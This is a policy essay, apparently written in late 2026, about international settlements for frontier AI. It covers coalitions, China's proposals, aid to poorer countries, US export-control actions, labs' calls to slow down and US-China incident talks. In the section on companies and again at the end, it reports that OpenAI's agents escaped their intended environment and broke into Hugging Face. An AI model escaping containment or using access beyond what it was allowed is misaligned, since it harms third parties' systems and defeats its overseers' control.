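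For AI, Brookings suggests that countries share what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. The proposal would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may reject a Chinese system at any price. Japan has made a start with Noetra, a project that builds models for robots and factories and is backed by 44 companies and organisations. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls.

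Money is the other obstacle. Brookings thinks a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI computing centres and hopes to attract €20 billion more. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The June order suggests this is only partly right, since the US government overruled a leading company almost at once. But only the government where a company is based has that kind of power, so middle powers may have to bargain with both the company and its home government.

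Washington might also object to independent coalitions. It leads Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories cooperate on chips, minerals and computing. In August Reuters reported that a draft State Department letter told governments they could not be members while also taking part in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a club of democracies.

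A coalition without the United States could keep trade open among its members and give them courts and rules they trust, but it could not restrain the leading AI state by itself. It would be most useful for bargaining jointly, because the United States would find it harder to punish thirty countries than to offer one of them a better deal.

### What China wants

China has benefited from parts of the existing order. It has a veto in the Security Council, and it became the world's largest exporter after joining the WTO in 2001. Chinese leaders usually present themselves as defenders of the UN and emphasise sovereignty and non-interference. They want the thin order without the liberal club, and they object to American alliances in Asia, sanctions that rely on the dollar, and outside pressure over human rights.

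China's proposals for AI follow the same pattern. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Cuba, Brazil and ten African states.

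Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Its stated aims are broad, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and members give up very little by committing to them. As with the cybercrime convention, though, China will have more influence in a forum it helped to found. Kazakhstan joined both this body and Pax Silica, which suggests some governments would rather take benefits from both sides than choose.

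A slowdown in AI development might suit China. Leicht notes that China is behind at the frontier but strong in manufacturing and in putting AI to use. If both countries stopped improving their best models, the United States would lose its main advantage while China kept building chip factories and robots, so an equal limit on training runs could look unequal to Washington. He expects Washington to demand that China also slow its chip industry and its use of AI, which China would probably refuse and inspectors could hardly check. China, in turn, worries that a permanent treaty limit on chips would keep it behind.

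### Member, treaty partner or outsider

A liberal order could admit China as a full member, sign treaties with it, or leave it out. Full membership has some precedent, since Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO. But Portugal was too small to change the alliance's purpose. China would be one of the two largest members of any order it joined, and rules against AI-powered repression would either exclude it or have no effect.

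The WTO is a more relevant case. Many Western politicians hoped membership would make China more liberal, and it did not. China has complied with many of the rulings against it, but the rules were poorly suited to an economy in which the state directs so much lending and investment. The United States lost patience and blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. An autocracy can therefore accept shared trade rules for a long time, but the rules have to cover what its government does in the economy.

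Leaving China out altogether would give it no reason to accept limits, as with Amodei's coalition. China could also offer other countries cheap technology without conditions.

The most workable answer is to give China a different status in each layer of the order. It would remain a full member of the UN and the WTO, become an equal partner in a treaty on the most dangerous AI, and stay outside the democracies' club. Ikenberry's layered account of the Cold War order allows for this. China would want some assurance that the club was not trying to overthrow its government, and a way to get more chips as verification improved. American critics would call both rewards for an adversary, but China probably would not sign a treaty without them.

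### Was the old order ever liberal for poorer countries?

Amitav Acharya, an international relations scholar at American University, has argued since *The End of American World Order* (2014) that the liberal order was never really global. For most of the Cold War it was a club of the West and a few partners, and many developing countries experienced it through coercion. He also thinks its admirers give the West too much credit for rules and ideas that other societies helped create.

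Plenty of evidence supports this charge. Only four African countries were among the UN's 51 founding members, because most of the continent was under colonial rule. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. From 1974 to 2004, rich countries used special quotas to limit clothing imports from poorer ones, although trade rules generally discouraged quotas. Chatham House describes hypocrisy as built into the order.

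Defenders of this order reply that poorer countries did better under it than under the empires before it. Dozens of colonies became independent states with a vote in the General Assembly, and few states have since disappeared through conquest. Open markets helped South Korea and later China grow rich. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019, although much of that fall came from China's own reforms.

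Two trade disputes show why both sides have a case: the WTO's rules gave small countries a fair hearing, but the strongest member could still ignore the result. Costa Rica challenged American limits on its underwear exports and won in 1997. Antigua won a case over online gambling in 2005, but the United States did not open its market, and the WTO could only allow Antigua to retaliate with trade measures worth up to $21 million a year.

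The demand for more votes follows from this history. Britain and France together have about 8% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, compared with about 6% for China and under 3% for India. In 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by half, which left their shares of the vote unchanged. Chatham House warns that such bodies will lose relevance and legitimacy if they do not redistribute votes. But governments that gain votes may not use them for liberal ends. Many emerging powers want an order that protects their autonomy, and even Japan might prefer a more limited one that leaves human rights to each state.

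### What poorer countries could offer and ask for

*The AI Divide* is mainly about states with industry and capital, and it offers little help to the poorest countries. Its advice to occupy an essential niche suits Germany far better than Malawi. Poorer countries do have some bargaining power. A few have important minerals, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt. Together, poorer countries also make up a large share of the UN's members. A treaty that limits AI would also need their cooperation, because it has to stop developers from moving to countries that have not signed. That would require inspectors and customs officers almost everywhere, including in poorer countries.

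Larger developing countries want to avoid dependence. Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa are paying for their own data infrastructure and for models trained on local languages and laws, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026). The poorest places have more basic needs, such as electricity and internet access. Kennedy (2026) counts roughly 700 million people without electricity and more than 2.5 billion offline in *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide*.

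Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) recommends that the US government help companies build data centres abroad and link them to healthcare, education and government services. In return, host countries would follow American export controls and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. Some governments would find this a fair trade, but it would give them no say in how anyone develops AI.

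Sharing some computing power with poorer countries would cost little compared with existing aid. One per cent of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI counts is about 200,000. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they would cost about $6.3 billion, or 3% of the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024. The chips would also need about 200 megawatts of electricity, buildings, engineers and regular access to new models. Universities and government offices would benefit long before villages without power.

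### What a small share of the gains would be worth

Poorer countries could instead ask for a fixed share of the wealth AI creates. The table assumes that the world economy is worth $120 trillion a year without AI, that 1% of the yearly gain from AI goes into a common fund, and that the fund divides it equally among the poorest billion people. For comparison, official aid was $212 billion in 2024, before the largest recent cuts.

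| Effect of AI on world output | 1% of the yearly gain | Compared with 2024 aid | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% larger | $120 billion | 0.6 times | $120 |
| Twice as large | $1.2 trillion | 5.7 times | $1,200 |
| Ten times as large | $10.8 trillion | 51 times | $10,800 |

The World Bank counts a country as low-income if its average income is below about $1,100 a year. If AI doubled world output, the payment alone would exceed that. If AI added only 10%, the fund would be smaller than 2024 aid budgets, and governments might use it as an excuse to cut aid further.

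A 1% share would be about three times the 0.33% of income that donors gave in aid in 2024. Most of the money in the lower rows comes from economic growth. In the tenfold case, paying the share would lower the rest of the world's score on Moorhouse's logarithmic scale by about 0.004 points, while someone who had lived on $1,000 a year would gain more than a full point.

The fund would have to draw on the whole economy. Leicht points out that even AI companies worth ten times as much as today's would be small beside the economies they disrupt, so a share in their profits could not pay for much. He prefers higher corporate taxes, with minimum rates agreed among allies. He expects data centres to keep otherwise mobile companies in places where governments can tax them. But few data centres are in poor countries, so a treaty would have to send the revenue abroad.

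Rich governments could easily promise all this today, because they would owe nothing until the gains arrived. They could also easily break the promise later, since the poorest countries could not punish them. A formula written into national tax law would be harder to abandon than a yearly aid budget such as USAID's, especially if payments began while they were still small.

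## Are governments moving towards such a settlement?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China was trying to negotiate anything like the agreements of the 1940s, although they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. A settlement can't benefit anyone until the strongest states agree to it. It needs a leading state that wants it, a rival willing to deal, a forum that can make decisions and voters who will accept the result. The United States is probably the main obstacle at the moment.

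### What the US government has done

The Trump administration has been fairly open about not wanting binding rules on AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal AI regulator, and gave the national aim as "global AI dominance". In May Trump postponed an executive order on testing at the last moment because he thought it might get in the way of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks developers to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Chesterman adds that the government's benchmarking process is classified.

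Ten days later the government went beyond asking, when the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to issue an order that took Anthropic's two strongest models offline until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar capabilities. In October an article in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

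This is only half encouraging. It confirms that a government can control a leading AI company under existing law, but export controls govern who may have a technology, and a president would probably need a new law to stop a company from training a stronger model at home. Export controls also leave a great deal to officials' discretion, and without published criteria, allies cannot plan for how they will be used.

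Pax Silica is the closest thing the administration has to an international order for AI. The State Department launched the 24-country group in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration that sets up no court or voting system. Each member's benefits, such as permission to buy advanced chips, depend mostly on its own negotiations with Washington, the kind of one-off bargaining that multilateral institutions were meant to replace.

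Pax Silica could still grow into something better. The 1947 trade agreement was also a stopgap, and it lasted nearly half a century. But from the start, that agreement had a strong central rule that the United States generally had to give all members any tariff cut it offered to one. Pax Silica has no such rule, and adding one would remove much of what the administration likes about it.

The administration also expects to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China's efforts to build its own AI chips were "probably many years behind". By Ikenberry's reasoning, a government that expects its lead to last has little reason to accept limits, and the administration has acted in line with that reasoning.

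### Companies that want everyone to slow down

People building AI have asked the US government for more than it has offered. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use and were not calling for a change of pace now.

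The signatories went to the government because a company that slows down alone would fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The signatories asked for an international effort and not just an American law because, they said, countries are under the same pressure.

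The mood became more urgent in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on frontier models. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

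At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and allow evaluators to work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

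The waiting period is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. If a company needed three months to produce each new generation, a wait of two to three months would stretch that to five or six, cutting progress to between half and three-fifths of its earlier speed. If generations came every two weeks, the same wait would slow progress far more.

A law like this would also make a treaty easier to sign. An American president cannot credibly promise China or Britain that American companies will stay below some limit unless the government has the legal power to stop them and people inside the laboratories to check. At present it has neither on a regular basis.

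*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December. The phrase usually means that an industry's largest firms get rules that suit them. The accusation has some force against compulsory testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is much weaker against the waiting period, which would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks also helped to stop the voluntary order in May, according to a *Politico* report that Ferguson cites, so he does not seem to object only to rules that come from Anthropic.

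It is hard to know how much the companies' support is worth. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, backed the call for a slowdown, while its co-founder Greg Brockman has supported Leading the Future, a political action committee that argues against AI rules and raised more than $125 million in a year.

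Anthropic has taken a small step alone by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate may be too pessimistic, but it supports the signatories' view that one company's restraint achieves very little.

### Talks between the United States and China

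China seems more willing to talk than the United States, though it may not accept limits. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The talks have gone ahead despite a bitter argument about copying. Chinese companies train models on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, which gives them part of the benefit of their rivals' research at low cost. In a memo before the presidents' May meeting, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Reuters reported in November that, in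 talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Both sides have a case, since distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Distillation is also a problem for several of the proposed settlements, which would offer countries access to the best models in return for a promise not to steal them. If a country can copy a good part of a model just by using it, access gives away some of what the promise was supposed to protect.

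Twelve days after the accusations, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Washington later that week, Trump and Xi approved an incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for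 testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

In Shenzhen the presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but Bessent's account leaves the scope unclear. AsiaOne quotes him as saying in one sentence that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would violate the first wording but might comply with the second. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is broader, but neither provided for verification.

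The incident channel is vague too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government would also have to be willing to report an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies, possibly while its rival was preparing new sanctions.

The Cold War suggests that a channel like this can be useful without quickly leading to a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their missiles until they signed SALT I in 1972. They agreed to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons in September 1971, only eight months before SALT I, but that agreement came out of talks over missile numbers that had begun almost two years earlier. The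 United States and China have no such talks about AI.

The most serious omission is chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September proposal left out American export controls on them. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened those controls, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The dispute remains unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Negotiators who cannot discuss chips will make little progress on verification. Delay may also make the problem harder. Bessent said that China, which is trying to build its own supply, had ordered few of the chips it could still buy legally.

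In June, Ferguson found little sign of an AI arms-control agreement and argued that China needs one because it is behind. The Soviet Union put off serious talks until it had caught up in nuclear forces. But Ferguson thinks it is dangerous to assume that China will wait, because Xi could reasonably fear an American cyberattack while only the United States has models like Mythos. China could try to gain control of Taiwan's chip factories without invading, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and challenging the United States to resist.

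Ferguson proposes a non-proliferation regime in which the two countries use their duopoly to keep the most dangerous models from spreading. This is probably the bargain that would appeal most to both governments, because other countries would bear many of the restrictions. It would not be a liberal order, and most middle powers would dislike it.

His claim about China's motives is less certain. Stalin was also behind in 1946, and he responded by building a bomb as fast as he could. So far China has asked for coordination while developing its own chips. That makes it a willing partner for talks about accidents. Nobody has tested whether China would let inspectors into its data centres, because the United States has not asked.

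### What the summits and the UN can decide

The first AI summit was at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm, and several governments founded institutes to test them. In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. Governments then lost interest in safety. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, and both soon removed "safety" from their institutes' names. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasised sharing AI's benefits.

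The UN moved more slowly. In 2024 its advisers estimated that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. That September UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Chesterman, who worked for the advisers, recalls that there was no appetite or money for anything more ambitious.

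| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and others that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary promises |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who first convened in July 2026 | The content of its own reports, which may not prescribe policy |
| UN dialogue on AI governance | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Nothing binding; the chairs summarise the discussion |
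| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments that ratify it | Binding duties on human rights and democracy, with exemptions for national security |
| US and Chinese dialogue | Two governments | Whatever both accept |

The scientific panel could be useful if it gave governments a shared account of how fast AI was improving, but it will struggle to do so if companies keep the best evidence secret. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel and the dialogue are also limited to non-military AI, which excludes the subjects that worry generals most.

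Chesterman warns against dismissing weak commitments, because human rights law began with broad but weak promises. It did, but binding global treaties came into force only 28 years after the Universal Declaration of 1948. The UN also treats companies lightly. In the 2024 agreement, member governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law by 2030, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

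Still, a missing forum is the easiest of these problems to solve. There was no suitable body in 1944 either, and the great powers met in a mansion in Washington. A lack of trained people could delay an agreement for longer, since it might need hundreds of inspectors. Ferguson puts the budget of the American testing institute at $10 million, less than a top laboratory may pay one senior researcher.

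### What voters want

American voters are worried about AI and want the government to act. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% thought the United States should establish safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Unusually, the two parties' voters agree. In a poll that Ferguson cites, almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 76% of all Americans. Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025, together worth $156 billion, though worries about electricity bills may explain much of that opposition.

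These polls show that voters would probably accept limits on AI companies, but they are much weaker evidence about limits on the United States, because they are about domestic rules. In the 1940s, pollsters asked Americans about joining a world organisation itself. Someone who wants safety tests for chatbots in 2026 may not want Chinese inspectors in a Texas data centre, or a treaty that lets Germany and Japan overrule an American president. There has also been no campaign to explain such a treaty comparable to the State Department's in 1944 and 1945.

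Some American liberals have started to plan for what comes after Trump. In *Rebuilding International Law*, a chapter in *The Reconstruction Papers*, Al-Sheikh (2026) argues that the old arrangements will not come back. The chapter describes Trump's contempt for international institutions as the end of a long pattern in which the United States used international law against others while protecting its allies from it. Al-Sheikh criticises liberals who are waiting for Trump to leave so that they can quietly restore the old order, and wants them to discuss what to build in its place.

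This fits the complaints of poorer countries, and an American president who accepted those complaints might offer them a fairer deal. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and so far these plans come from one side of American politics. Because AI safety has support in both parties and international law does not, a president seeking 67 votes would be tempted to present a treaty as protection against dangerous AI and leave out courts, trade and aid. Such a treaty would be more likely to pass, but it would look more like arms control than a liberal order.

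### How soon this could change

Talks with China could move fastest, because the two presidents can agree on small things without a vote. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments could name the officials who will answer the incident channel, and define a serious incident, within weeks if both wanted to. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington could upset the détente first.

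A new Congress meets in January 2027, and many of its members want to regulate AI. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, rather than the states, has to do this because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. Federal regulation also makes sense for a settlement, since other governments can hardly negotiate with individual states. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law would need either the support of a president who prefers light regulation or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. A modest law on testing and incident reports seems possible in 2027, but Amodei's waiting period seems unlikely.

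Congress could pass a resolution in favour of international limits on the most dangerous AI without the president's signature, as it did in 1943 with resolutions in favour of an international organisation. The resolution would not bind anyone, but other governments would learn from it whether a later treaty had a chance in the Senate, which they have no good way to find out now.

The American position on a full settlement probably will not change until a new president takes office in January 2029, a little over two years from now, and it may not change then. If AI research at the leading companies continues at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, without accelerating further, that period will bring more than four years of progress at the earlier rate.

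A serious accident could bring a settlement sooner. The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild test of this. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused some of its work, leading executives had called for a slowdown, and the United States and China had agreed on the incident channel, although Bessent might have proposed it anyway. California later sued OpenAI. No major government responded by proposing a treaty, so prompting one would probably take a considerably worse incident.
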